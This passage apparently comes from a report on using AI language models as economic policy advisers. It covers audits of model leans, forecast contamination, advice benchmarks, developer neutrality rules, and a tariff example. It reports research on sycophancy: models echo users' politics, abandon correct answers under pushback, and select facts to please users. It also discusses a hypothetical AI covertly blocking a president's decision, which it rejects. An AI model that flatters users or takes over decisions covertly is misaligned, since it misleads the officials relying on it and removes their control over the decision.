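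Lee and colleagues tested several other explanations. When they matched the two groups of claims by subject and difficulty, leaving 352 in each, a gap of 9.5 points remained. Using five different prompts made little difference. They also compared two Qwen language models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. The gap existed before this training and grew after it, from 10 to 20 points in the smaller model. None of these tests rules out the possibility that language models have learned what journals tend to publish. For a user, the cause matters less than the fact that an answer about healthcare was less reliable when the truth favoured markets.

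The researchers then tried to steer the answers by adding one solved example from a similar field. An example in which the market side was right should have helped with other claims of that kind. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on those claims from 51 to 66 percent but lowered Llama 3.2-3B's from 49 to 45 percent. Across all 20 language models, market-side answers to those claims became 4.6 points less common. The comparison is rough because not every claim had a suitable example. Still, a ministry that hopes to correct its language model's lean by adding a counterexample to the prompt should first check whether this works with that model.

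Economists would not necessarily score higher. *EconCausal* reports that three economists, who each answered ten questions from one of the benchmark's tasks, got 7 of 30 right (23.3 percent), while commercial language models got 50.3 percent right on the same questions. The sample is small, and many questions were outside the economists' fields, but the result suggests that even trained readers find it hard to guess the direction of a published result.

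### The weights behind a recommendation

In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) studied language models' value judgments rather than their predictions. The study used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an option at once to measure how much each one matters. The language model played a minister or central bank governor deciding on a policy, such as a stimulus package or a tax reform. Each scenario gave a high or low forecast for each of seven outcomes, and the model rated the policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

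Seven outcomes with two levels each make 128 combinations, so five policies gave 640 scenarios. GPT-4o-mini rated each scenario 100 times. Its average ratings differed as follows.

| Change in the forecast | Change in the rating |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
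| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Higher growth | +2.9 |

Four other language models rated the stimulus package, and unemployment affected each one's ratings the most. High unemployment lowered GPT-4o's rating by 36 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 42. Chupilkin concludes that language models lean left on economic policy.

These numbers resemble the weights in a loss function, but they depend on how large a change each scenario described. High growth was 1.5 percentage points above low growth, while high inflation was 3 points above low inflation. Per percentage point, the rating changed by about 2.0 for growth and 2.4 for inflation, which is nearly the same. The scenarios gave no number for "more environmental harm", so nobody can say how much the rating should have changed in response. The table's ranking shows which changes affected GPT-4o-mini's ratings most in these scenarios, but not what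 the model would give up for one more point of growth.

The experiment still shows the problem of unstated weights. The language models had to reply with a single number and no explanation, and their ratings followed consistent priorities that no user had chosen. GPT-4o-mini did adjust to the setting, giving inflation about twice as much weight in the central bank scenario as in the others. A minister who received only the rating could not have known what those priorities were or that they changed with the setting.

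### Why the audits find opposite leans

Gürdal and Torul also tested for a political lean, and their main result points in the opposite direction. American economists call the market-oriented tradition associated with Chicago "freshwater" and the more interventionist one associated with the coastal universities "saltwater". The researchers classed panellists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater and those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater, then checked which group's votes each language model matched more often on the same statement.

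Ten of the 15 language models matched freshwater economists more often than saltwater economists, but the differences are small. Compared with economists in neither group, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 points more likely to match a freshwater economist and 1.9 points more likely to match a saltwater one. GPT-5.2 showed practically no difference.

The same study found the reverse when it compared reasoning instead of votes. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, and picked the 346 statements on which the two imitations clearly disagreed. Of the 15 language models, all but Grok 4.1 gave reasoning closer to the imitation of Acemoglu.

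| Evidence | Compared with | Who applied the political labels | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Gürdal and Torul | Votes of real economists | The researchers, by employer | Slightly toward markets |
| Reasoning in Gürdal and Torul | Imitations of two economists | Claude Sonnet 4.6, by imitating them | Toward intervention |
| Predictions in Lee and colleagues | Published results | Four language models | Mostly toward intervention |
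| Ratings in Chupilkin | No outside standard | The researcher, by interpreting the weights | Left of centre |

These results can all be true at once. An adviser could care a lot about unemployment and also agree with Chicago economists that a particular tariff would increase it. Chupilkin's method would place that adviser on the left, while comparing votes on the tariff would place it on the right. The studies also tested different sets of language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest freshwater lean in its votes and is one of the three exceptions in Lee and colleagues' results, so the two studies roughly agree on that model.

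The five-point scale may also partly explain the freshwater result. An answer counted as a match only if it had the same strength of wording, and the language models almost never chose "strongly agree". They would therefore tend to match economists who also avoid that answer, whatever their politics. Consistent with this, all 15 models were less likely to match panellists who reported high confidence. If freshwater economists choose the strongest answers slightly less often, that alone could produce a difference of one or two points. Counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as the same answer would show whether it does.

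Some of language models' political leanings don't fit on a left-right scale. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany and found a common pattern across countries and models. It attributes the pattern to public debate, which pays far more attention to housing and youth unemployment than to pensions and routine healthcare spending. A finance ministry would probably find this more useful than an overall political score. *POW* (2025) tested which arguments language models are willing to make. Most models would argue for positions further left than their own default, but not for views that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal. An AI with that limitation could make a weaker case for one side of a tariff debate without saying anything false.

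The most relevant check on a language model's advice about a specific policy is a test in the same policy area. A health ministry could take twenty published findings on health policy, half of them favourable to markets, and see which ones its model gets wrong.

### Forecasts and remembered answers

Forecasts can be graded against later statistics. Economists usually test a forecasting method on past data, for example by forecasting 2006 from data available in 2005 and comparing the forecast with what happened. This is harder with a language model trained in 2025, because its training data includes information about 2006. Researchers often try to solve this by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date.

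In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), economists at the Bank of Russia, tested whether language models follow an instruction to ignore knowledge from after a given date. One prompt gives the date as May 15, 2005, lists the American interest rate, growth and inflation at the time, and asks for the interest rate a year later. It tells the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt is identical except that the dates are moved to 2030 and 2031. A model that followed the instruction would have no reason to give different forecasts, since it would have the same information about 2005 as about 2030.

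The researchers repeated this for 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025, with forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. They collected 100 answers to each prompt from Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were among the leading open language models when the experiments began. All three models failed for all three variables, and they failed again in a second version that let them use knowledge up to the date of the forecast.

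The differences were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8 percent, inflation 3.7 percent and the interest rate 1 percent. When given the true date, the language models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates. When the date was given as 2030, they emphasized inflation more. One forecast by Qwen3, supposedly made in August 2008, even cited the "sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009".

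Failing the test does not prove that a language model recalled the answer. Its forecasts might differ between years for another reason, and the researchers found that changing the date beyond 2025 sometimes shifted the forecasts too, though usually by much less. A human forecaster in November 2008 would also have known that a bank had just collapsed. But a model's training data contains no articles from next year, so its record on 2008 is a poor guide to how well it will forecast next year.

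*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by testing only figures not yet published. For releases from December 2025 to early May 2026, four language models with web search estimated 16 American indicators, including growth, inflation and unemployment, every hour until the official release. The researchers compared the estimates with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists, and gave more weight to indicators that usually move share prices.

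A score of zero means a model did as well as the consensus, and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three models scored below zero. On average, the models beat the consensus on production and housing but did worse on consumer spending and inflation. In simulated betting on consumer prices, the consensus and the Cleveland Fed's estimates outperformed all four models, a result that would matter more to a central bank than GPT-5's tie.

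In July and August 2026 the researchers also tested a team of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, in which one researched the figure and another checked it independently. The team scored 0.020, while the same model working alone scored −0.080. The lone model strayed too far from the consensus and got the direction right only 38 percent of the time, while the team stayed closer to the consensus and got it right 54 percent of the time. Two months contain few releases, so the improvement may not last, but it is a reason to have a second agent check any estimate that differs sharply from what professionals expect.

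Zhao and colleagues graded single numbers, so stating that a figure was hard to estimate did not improve a language model's score. Tests based on prediction markets, where people bet on events, grade probabilities. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) takes this approach. It also describes an earlier test in which the combined forecasts of 12 language models rivalled those of a human crowd on 31 yes-or-no questions. A test of economic advice would also have to grade ranges.

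### Policy choices in simulated economies

A correct forecast doesn't show that a language model would recommend a good policy, since nobody can rerun the economy with a different interest rate. To test this inside economic models, *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) connects a language model to six of them, including New Keynesian models and a real-business-cycle model. Each quarter, the language model receives the state of the simulated economy and chooses a policy, such as a change in the interest rate. A loss function scores the result.

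The October 2026 version of the study has no results yet for its language model, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. It does report results for policies the researchers chose by hand. In a simulated recession, a small interest rate cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. Cutting rates is the textbook response to a recession, but its benefits take time and the loss was measured over only a short period. In a simulation with high inflation and weak output, a small rate increase slightly reduced the loss under weights that emphasized inflation more, while a much larger increase raised the loss under the standard weights.

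A language model trained on such a score could learn that doing nothing is safest, so Dubey and colleagues plan to vary the period and the weights. They also plan to report the results for each economic model separately, along with the worst case, which would help a minister who doesn't know which economic model is right. But the language model's explanations don't count toward the score, so it would measure how well an AI makes policy rather than how well it advises someone else.

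### Which results still apply

By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had replaced all of their models in these studies with newer ones. The newest models in the panel and journal studies were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chupilkin tested older models, such as GPT-4o-mini. The summer 2026 test of agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was no longer new at the time.

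Newer language models may lean differently from earlier ones, but they haven't necessarily lost their leans. Lee and colleagues found that recent releases did relatively better on market-side claims than earlier ones, and all three exceptions were recent. In Gürdal and Torul's results, language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI moved toward the imitation of Cochrane over time, while those from Google and DeepSeek moved toward the imitation of Acemoglu. A newer model can also score worse than the one it replaces. Grok 4 matched the panel on 59.0 percent of the statements, and its successor, Grok 4.1, matched it on 45.2 percent. A finance ministry that switches to a new version should therefore run its own checks again.

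### Grading the advice itself

None of the tests so far would show whether an AI had told a minister that its recommendation depends on how much unemployment matters. Tests of written policy advice come closer to measuring this, but they mostly grade content. *PolicyLLM* (2026) gives credit for each key point that an answer shares with a reference answer. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) scores similarity and factual consistency with a reference text. If the reference leaves a value judgment unstated, an answer that does the same can get full marks.

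*Sci2Pol* (2025) grades policy briefs on depth, unsupported claims, readability and how easily a reader could act on them. "Vague or speculative advice" scores at most 2 out of 5 on that last criterion. This limit is reasonable for a brief that avoids a clear conclusion, but a grader could easily apply it to one that correctly explains why the evidence is inconclusive. *POLIS-Bench* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks do not adequately cover trade-offs and conflicting values in policy analysis.

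Research on political neutrality has gone further in grading how an answer treats different views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests two measures:

- coverage = views in the answer that people actually hold / all views that people actually hold
- validity = views in the answer that people actually hold / all views in the answer

Suppose economists hold three positions on a tax cut, and an AI describes two of them plus two that no economist holds. Its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 1/2. Validity penalises an AI for inventing a school of thought to seem balanced. But both measures count a view held by 5 percent of economists the same as one held by 80 percent, so an economic version would also have to check whether the answer conveys how much support each view has.

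*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) has people rate answers to open-ended political questions and defines neutrality as balanced approval across groups. It points out that adding one group's perspective can reduce another's approval, and that longer answers are harder to read. But approval is a risky standard for facts. If importers pay most of a tariff, supporters of the tariff may dislike an answer that includes this fact, and removing it would make approval more balanced.

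A test of economic advice could start from an invented case, because the grader then knows what the right answer depends on. The central bank committee of Ada, Ben and Cora, who put different weights on unemployment, would work well. The grader would give an AI the same briefing three times, once for each member. The AI should give Ada and Cora each a firm recommendation and tell Ben that his choice depends on how strongly interest rates affect prices. Its estimates of inflation and unemployment should be the same in all three answers.

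The next step would be to give the advice to real readers and ask what would change their decision. The advice has worked if readers who share Ben's weight ask for better evidence on the effect of interest rates. Correct numbers are not enough if those readers remember only that the AI said "raise". A grader could also ask them how likely they think each outcome is and compare their replies with the probabilities in the briefing.

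Testing readers is slow, so developers will want a language model to do most of the grading. In *PolicyLLM*, the correlation between a language model's grades and those of doctoral candidates in public policy was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. But the graders had a list of key points to look for. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, two of the three language models used as graders gave their own texts higher scores. An automatic grader for economic advice should therefore come from a different developer than the AI it grades and check for specific items, such as a stated weight, a range and the assumption that would reverse the recommendation.

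## Developers' rules for contested questions and pressure from the user

Developers publish rules for how their language models should behave and use these rules in training. The US government has added conditions for the language models it buys. These rules aren't specific to economics, but they apply to questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage.

### Three sets of rules

Anthropic's current rules for Claude, *Claude's Constitution*, date from January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, who wrote them, want people across the political spectrum to regard Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should still answer clearly, and *Claude's Constitution* treats deliberately vague answers, which it calls "epistemic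 cowardice", as a breach of honesty. Companies that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last updated on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), GPT should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it should not infer such a request from what it thinks people want to hear. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in substance to the old one. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what GPT should do in difficult cases.

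In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" that set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to write these principles into contracts. A language model must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Its developer must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

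Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) passed on the requirements in a letter that May. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it. It does not apply to national security systems or the chatbots that citizens use at home.

| | Uncertainty | Opinions | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Match confidence to the evidence, even against official bodies | Withhold them on hot-button issues by default | Present several perspectives where the evidence or moral views are divided |
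| OpenAI | Be truthful about what is uncertain | Take a side only on explicit request | Approach the question objectively, whatever the user hopes to hear |
| US government | Acknowledge incomplete or contradictory information | No built-in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them | Be neutral and nonpartisan |

### The minimum wage under each set of rules

In 2019 the CBO analyzed a plan to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour by 2025. Its median estimate was a loss of 1.3 million jobs, with a two-thirds chance of a loss between about zero and 3.7 million. The CBO also expected 17 million workers to get a raise. A legislator with these figures might ask an AI whether to vote for the plan.

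Under all three sets of rules, the AI should tell the legislator that the job losses are uncertain. Anthropic's rules go furthest because they also let Claude disagree with the CBO if it has good evidence. A federal agency can ask a vendor how its language model handles information that is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Labour ministries in other countries could usefully ask the same before buying a model.

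The rules differ more on opinions. By default, Claude would decline to say how it would vote. GPT would also start with an objective answer but could argue for either side if the legislator asked. The federal rules would permit a built-in preference for higher wages, as long as the legislator could easily see it. Their ban on partisan judgments covers only what developers do intentionally, so it would not clearly apply to a lean that a language model learned from economics journals.

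Anthropic's definition of balance is the most useful for economics because it depends on whether there is a consensus. Economists disagree about how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate, so Claude should present more than one view. Hardly any economists doubt that a $100 minimum wage would eliminate a great many jobs, so Claude can say that it would. The definition works only if Claude correctly judges whether economists agree, and an expert panel can help with that.

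In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) considers objectivity too incoherent an idea to build on. He would call an answer neutral if as many people as possible on each side said it fairly included their perspective, and if the approval rate was the same on both sides. Like other standards based on approval, this one works better for the values in the minimum wage debate than for the estimate of the effect on jobs.

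None of these rules would stop an AI from giving a conditional recommendation, which is usable advice that doesn't reveal the AI's own opinion. The CBO's figures imply about 13 raises for each lost job at the median estimate, and fewer than 5 at the high end of the range for job losses. The AI could tell the legislator to vote for the plan if 5 raises would be worth one lost job, and against it if even 13 would not. If the legislator's threshold is between those numbers, the vote depends on the evidence about job losses.

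### How developers test for even-handedness

Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025, as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argued that the company was adapting Claude to current political demands. That may be true, but Anthropic released the test for anyone to use, so others can judge it by its method.

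The test consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One pair consists of a request to argue that the Democratic approach to healthcare is superior and a request to argue the same for the Republican approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent. KnowTechie reported 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4.

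One of the models being tested also graded the replies, which is awkward. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 grade replies too, and the two graders agreed 92 percent of the time. Human graders agreed with each other less often, about 85 percent of the time. The results on a second measure are more worrying for economic advice, because a language model can evidently be very even-handed across two users while telling each of them only one side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing arguments in only 28 percent of its replies, and Opus 4.1 in 46 percent.

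OpenAI had published its own evaluation a month earlier. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the wording of each topic ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. An AI grader looked for five faults:

- stating a political opinion as the language model's own
- covering only one side
- escalating the user's charged language
- dismissing the user's view
- refusing to answer without a good reason

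GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than OpenAI's earlier language models. The remaining bias appeared mostly in replies to emotionally charged questions, and strongly liberal wording affected replies more than strongly conservative wording did. This test is closer to real use than Anthropic's because people with strong views seldom phrase questions neutrally.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers all replies, most of which are not about politics. A ministry would need the rate among political replies. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all replies would be 1 percent of the political ones.

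The results above are for models that their developers have since replaced, so they are little evidence of which current model is fairest. OpenAI has also compared its Spec with public opinion, and found that people's rankings of answers matched rankings based on the Spec about 80 percent of the time, with political content among the areas where they differed most. People who think an answer about the minimum wage is biased may therefore be objecting to the rule that GPT followed.

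### Symmetrical and wrong

A language model can score perfectly on a paired test and still mislead users. Suppose one user asks for the case that a $15 minimum wage would destroy jobs and another asks for the case that it would not. The model could write two equally polished essays that both misstate the evidence, claiming in the first that the plan will certainly eliminate 3.7 million jobs and in the second that economists have proved it will eliminate none.

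Paired tests can also penalise an accurate answer. If one claim has much stronger evidence than the other, two honest essays will not be equally well supported, and a grader who rewards equal support encourages false balance. To avoid this, someone has to check the claims against the research, which takes more work than comparing two essays.

A tester could make the method more suitable for economics by asking the same factual question twice, once as a restaurant owner and once as a union organizer, and checking that the estimate of lost jobs and its range stay the same. This check also matters for OpenAI's new Model Spec, which adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. A memory that someone owns a restaurant is a good reason to discuss payroll, but it should not raise the estimate of job losses.

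### How pressure from users changes advice

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated it on political questions in 2022. They gave models a short biography of an invented user with liberal or conservative views, then asked a question such as whether a smaller government with fewer services would be better. The larger models tended to give the answer that matched the user's views.

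Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found one likely reason AI assistants tend to agree with users. Developers train language models partly on people's choices between two answers, and people were more likely to choose an answer that agreed with their views. The team also asked five AI assistants factual questions and challenged their answers with a line like "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised and changed their answers, even when they had been right.

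An AI is sometimes right to change its answer when a user objects. In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues tested three language models on mathematical and medical questions and then argued against their answers. The models changed their answers in 58 percent of cases, from wrong to right in about 44 percent and from right to wrong in about 15 percent. A model that never changed its answer would have avoided the new errors but missed the more numerous corrections. The decision should depend on whether the user has offered new evidence or a better argument. For example, an AI should revise its answer if a minister points out that the CBO has published a newer estimate, but not if the minister only repeats the objection more firmly.

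In the experiments most relevant to policy advice, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the challenging one highly biased. The agreeable chatbot changed people's views mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while people enjoyed the conversation mainly because it validated them.

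Selective use of facts is also harder to correct than flattery. OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on free and cheaper plans on the day it published the new Spec, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). That can remove the compliments, but an AI can still select its facts to please the user. A legislator who supports the $15 minimum wage might hear that job losses "could be close to zero", while one who opposes it hears that they "could reach 3.7 million". Both statements fit the CBO's range, and neither legislator would notice a problem without seeing the other's answer. Askell and colleagues count such selective emphasis as deception.

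Pressure can also come from the way a user asks a question. "How should we compensate the workers who will lose their jobs?" assumes that the policy will cost jobs, and an AI that goes straight to compensation schemes has accepted that assumption. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its language models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Here the premise is uncertain rather than false, so the AI could give the range of estimated job losses in one sentence and then answer the question.

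### Would an AI stop a bad idea?

Claudia Sahm's objection to replacing White House economists with AI was partly about this problem. Much of a staff economist's value lies in stopping flawed proposals before the public hears about them. For example, an official suggests a tax credit, an economist explains that employers would collect it for workers they already planned to hire, and the idea goes no further. Sahm argued that AI tends not to object in this way. If the official asks it to draft the tax credit, it will probably write a good draft without mentioning the flaw.

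Developers and ministries can change this tendency. Under the new Spec, GPT should point out overlooked consequences and then leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as warning people about a mistake but letting them make it. A ministry could go further and have a second AI agent argue against every proposal before it reaches the minister. The agent would have no career to protect, whereas a junior economist might keep quiet to stay on good terms with the boss.

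But an official can rephrase a question until the AI agrees, or close the window. A human adviser is harder to ignore. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Gary Cohn, Donald Trump's chief economic adviser, once took a letter from the president's desk to stop him from signing it and ending a trade agreement with South Korea. In March 2018, Cohn announced his resignation after losing an argument over steel and aluminium tariffs, which made his objection public.

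An AI adviser should not hide a letter to block an elected president's decision, however bad the letter is, because an adviser who secretly does this has taken over the decision. Askell and colleagues want Claude to raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action on its own. A human adviser can legitimately resign in public, but an AI has no real equivalent. Cohn's defeat over the tariffs shows that human economists cannot always stop an idea they oppose.

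Sahm is probably right about what happens when an official simply asks a chatbot for a draft. A ministry can do better, as her critics say, but only if the official making the proposal does not control the objections. For example, the chief economist could write the reviewing agent's instructions, and the agent's strongest objection could go to the minister with the proposal. The official could answer the objection but not delete it.

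### Advice and advocacy

A minister may want advice on whether to raise the minimum wage, but may also reasonably ask an AI adviser to write the strongest case for raising it. Askell and colleagues do not treat a persuasive essay as a lie, because Claude and the user both know that it need not reflect Claude's own view. Constantin (2026) likewise reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that GPT can take a side when asked.

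The AI should disclose whatever could change the minister's decision. For the minimum wage, this includes the range of job losses, the best evidence against the recommendation and the number of raises that would justify one lost job. The AI should also state any assumptions it has made about the minister's goals.

An AI asked to argue for a policy has more freedom in what it emphasizes. In a speech for the $15 minimum wage, it can open with the 17 million workers who would get a raise and spend most of the speech on them. It cannot claim that no jobs will be lost, because a request for a strong case doesn't justify false claims. In a separate note, it should tell the minister which claims are weakest and that opponents will cite the estimate of 1.3 million lost jobs. The minister needs this note even more than a neutral reader would, because opponents will find those weaknesses.

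If a one-sided text could pass for neutral analysis, its audience also needs to know that it is one-sided. People expect a campaign speech to take a side, but members of parliament would not expect that of a document called "Economic Assessment of the Minimum Wage". If the minister asked for only the favourable evidence, the document should be labelled on its first page as a case for the policy. Otherwise the AI helps the minister practise what Pielke calls stealth advocacy. The federal neutrality principle does not solve this problem, because the minister, as the user, asked for the slant, and the members of parliament never see the prompt.

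Some requests mix the two. A minister might write, "We're raising the minimum wage to $15. Prepare the impact assessment." The minister has already decided, but an impact assessment is supposed to inform people who may still disagree. The AI should write a balanced assessment and offer to write a separate speech supporting the policy. If it sees a serious problem with the policy, it should say so before starting, when changing course is still easy.

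### Who is accountable?

Under Vought's guidance, humans remain accountable for federal decisions that involve language models. That is the right principle, but an official can sign off on an analysis without understanding it. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte repaid the Australian government part of its fee for a report worth about A$440,000, after a university researcher found references to works that did not exist. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the report. The government could hold Deloitte responsible, but it learned of the errors only because an outsider checked the report.

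Readers can find an invented reference much more easily than they can notice that an AI left out a plausible scenario or chose a fiscal multiplier of 1.5 when most of the evidence pointed to less than 1. If the policy then fails, the minister can blame the analysts, the analysts can blame the AI, and the AI's developer can reply that the developer never recommended using the figure that way.

A ministry can prevent much of this by making one official responsible for each analysis and requiring that official to be able to defend its main assumptions without the AI's help. An official who cannot explain why the analysis uses a multiplier of 1.5, for example, should not sign it. The ministry should also keep the prompts, the version of the language model, the sources and any instructions to revise the draft. If someone wrote "make the job losses less prominent", an auditor could see that a person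 introduced the slant. Officials may give such instructions by phone to avoid leaving a record, but they also do this with human staff.

### When many governments ask the same AI

If many governments rely on a few language models, they may all make the same mistake. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct. Suppose five governments each have an adviser who is wrong one time in five. If the advisers err independently, all five will be wrong together about once in 3,000 decisions. If the governments all use the same AI, that will happen once in five decisions. Each government is still wrong one time in five on average, but when neighbouring countries all cut spending too far in the same year, they also reduce demand for one another's exports.

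Human economists make shared mistakes too. In 2013 Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined growth forecasts for 26 European economies, many of which had been cutting their budgets after the financial crisis. They found that growth fell short of the forecasts by about one percentage point for each additional percent of GDP in planned cuts. Forecasters had apparently assumed fiscal multipliers of around 0.5, but the true figure early in the crisis was probably above 1.

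A few language models should therefore be compared with a profession that already shares textbooks, data and forecasts. The language models still look worse, because their answers in Gürdal and Torul's study were much more alike than the economists'. Buying from a second developer would help only a little, since language models from different companies also gave similar answers. A government gains more by having its own economists write down an estimate before they see the AI's, and by asking the AI to work through several economic models instead of the one it would choose by default.

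Differences between governments also make mistakes easier to discover. Blanchard and Leigh could detect the forecasters' error because some countries had planned much deeper cuts than others. If every finance ministry had followed the same advice and cut by the same share of GDP, growth would have fallen short of forecasts everywhere, and it would have been much harder to tell whether the cuts were to blame.

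## A worked example: advising on a broad tariff

Suppose an American senator asks an AI adviser, "Should we put a 10 percent tariff on all imports?" Several research groups have estimated the effects of this policy, and in 2025 the United States raised its average tariff by about 10 percentage points. The government also published a formula for its 2025 tariffs, which shows how a precise calculation can mislead.

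### The formula of April 2025

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced tariffs of 10 to 50 percent on nearly every country. *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, a note from the Office of the US Trade Representative, explains the method. For each country, officials looked for the tariff rate that would eliminate the US trade deficit with that country.

Let m be US imports from a country, x US exports to it, and t the tariff. The pass-through to import prices is φ, and ε is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 percent. A tariff then reduces imports by ε × φ × t × m. If this has to equal the deficit, m − x, the tariff is

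t = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

The officials set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out that these multiply to 1 and drop out, leaving the deficit divided by imports. The White House generally halved the result and set a minimum of 10 percent.

In 2024 Americans bought $136.6 billion of goods from Vietnam and sold it $13.1 billion. The deficit of $123.5 billion was 90 percent of imports from Vietnam, and the White House announced a tariff of 46 percent, slightly more than half that percentage.

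*President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, identified an error in the value of φ. The study behind the 0.25 had found low pass-through to shop prices, but the formula needs the pass-through to import prices, which the same study found to be almost complete. AEI used 0.945 instead. The officials' note also cites evidence that ε is nearer 2 than 4 in the long run. The table shows how these values change Vietnam's rate.

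| ε | φ | Tariff that closes the deficit | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 90% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 24% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 48% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 181% | 90% |

Better parameters would not fix the method, because there is no good reason for trade with each country to balance. In *Trump’s Reciprocal Tariff Calculations Are Nonsense, Will Punish Mutually Beneficial Trade*, Cole imagines three countries that each sell a surplus crop to one neighbour and buy what they lack from the other. Every pair has a large trade imbalance even though no country is cheating. The formula also gave the same 10 percent rate to Singapore, which is relatively open to trade, and Brazil, which makes much more use of tariffs.

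Soon after the announcement, people on X noticed that chatbots suggested much the same formula. Reporters at The Verge asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for "an easy way" to calculate tariffs that would drive each bilateral deficit to zero (article reposted by Low, 2025). All four suggested basically the same method, and Grok and Claude proposed halving the result. According to Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI*, Grok also warned about the method's assumptions.

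This does not prove that the White House used a chatbot. Officials credited the Council of Economic Advisers, and anyone who accepts the goal of zero bilateral deficits and wants an easy method will probably choose this one. The test still shows the danger of answering a question without examining its goal. A good adviser would have asked why trade with Vietnam should balance before calculating anything.

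### What the senator is proposing

A 10 percent tariff could replace the existing tariffs or come on top of them. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the 2025 tariffs because the president lacked the authority to impose them. The administration replaced them with a 10 percent tariff on nearly all trading partners, which expired after 150 days, and then imposed others. *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the average rate was about 12 percent in late November and that the next round would probably raise it above 14 percent. *How Trump's newest tariffs could impact Americans and the economy* (PBS News, 2026) reported that this round would include a 20 percent tariff on most Chinese products.

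The AI should ask which version the senator means. The rest of this example assumes that Congress would permanently add 10 percentage points to the existing tariff rate on each import.

### What the estimates assume

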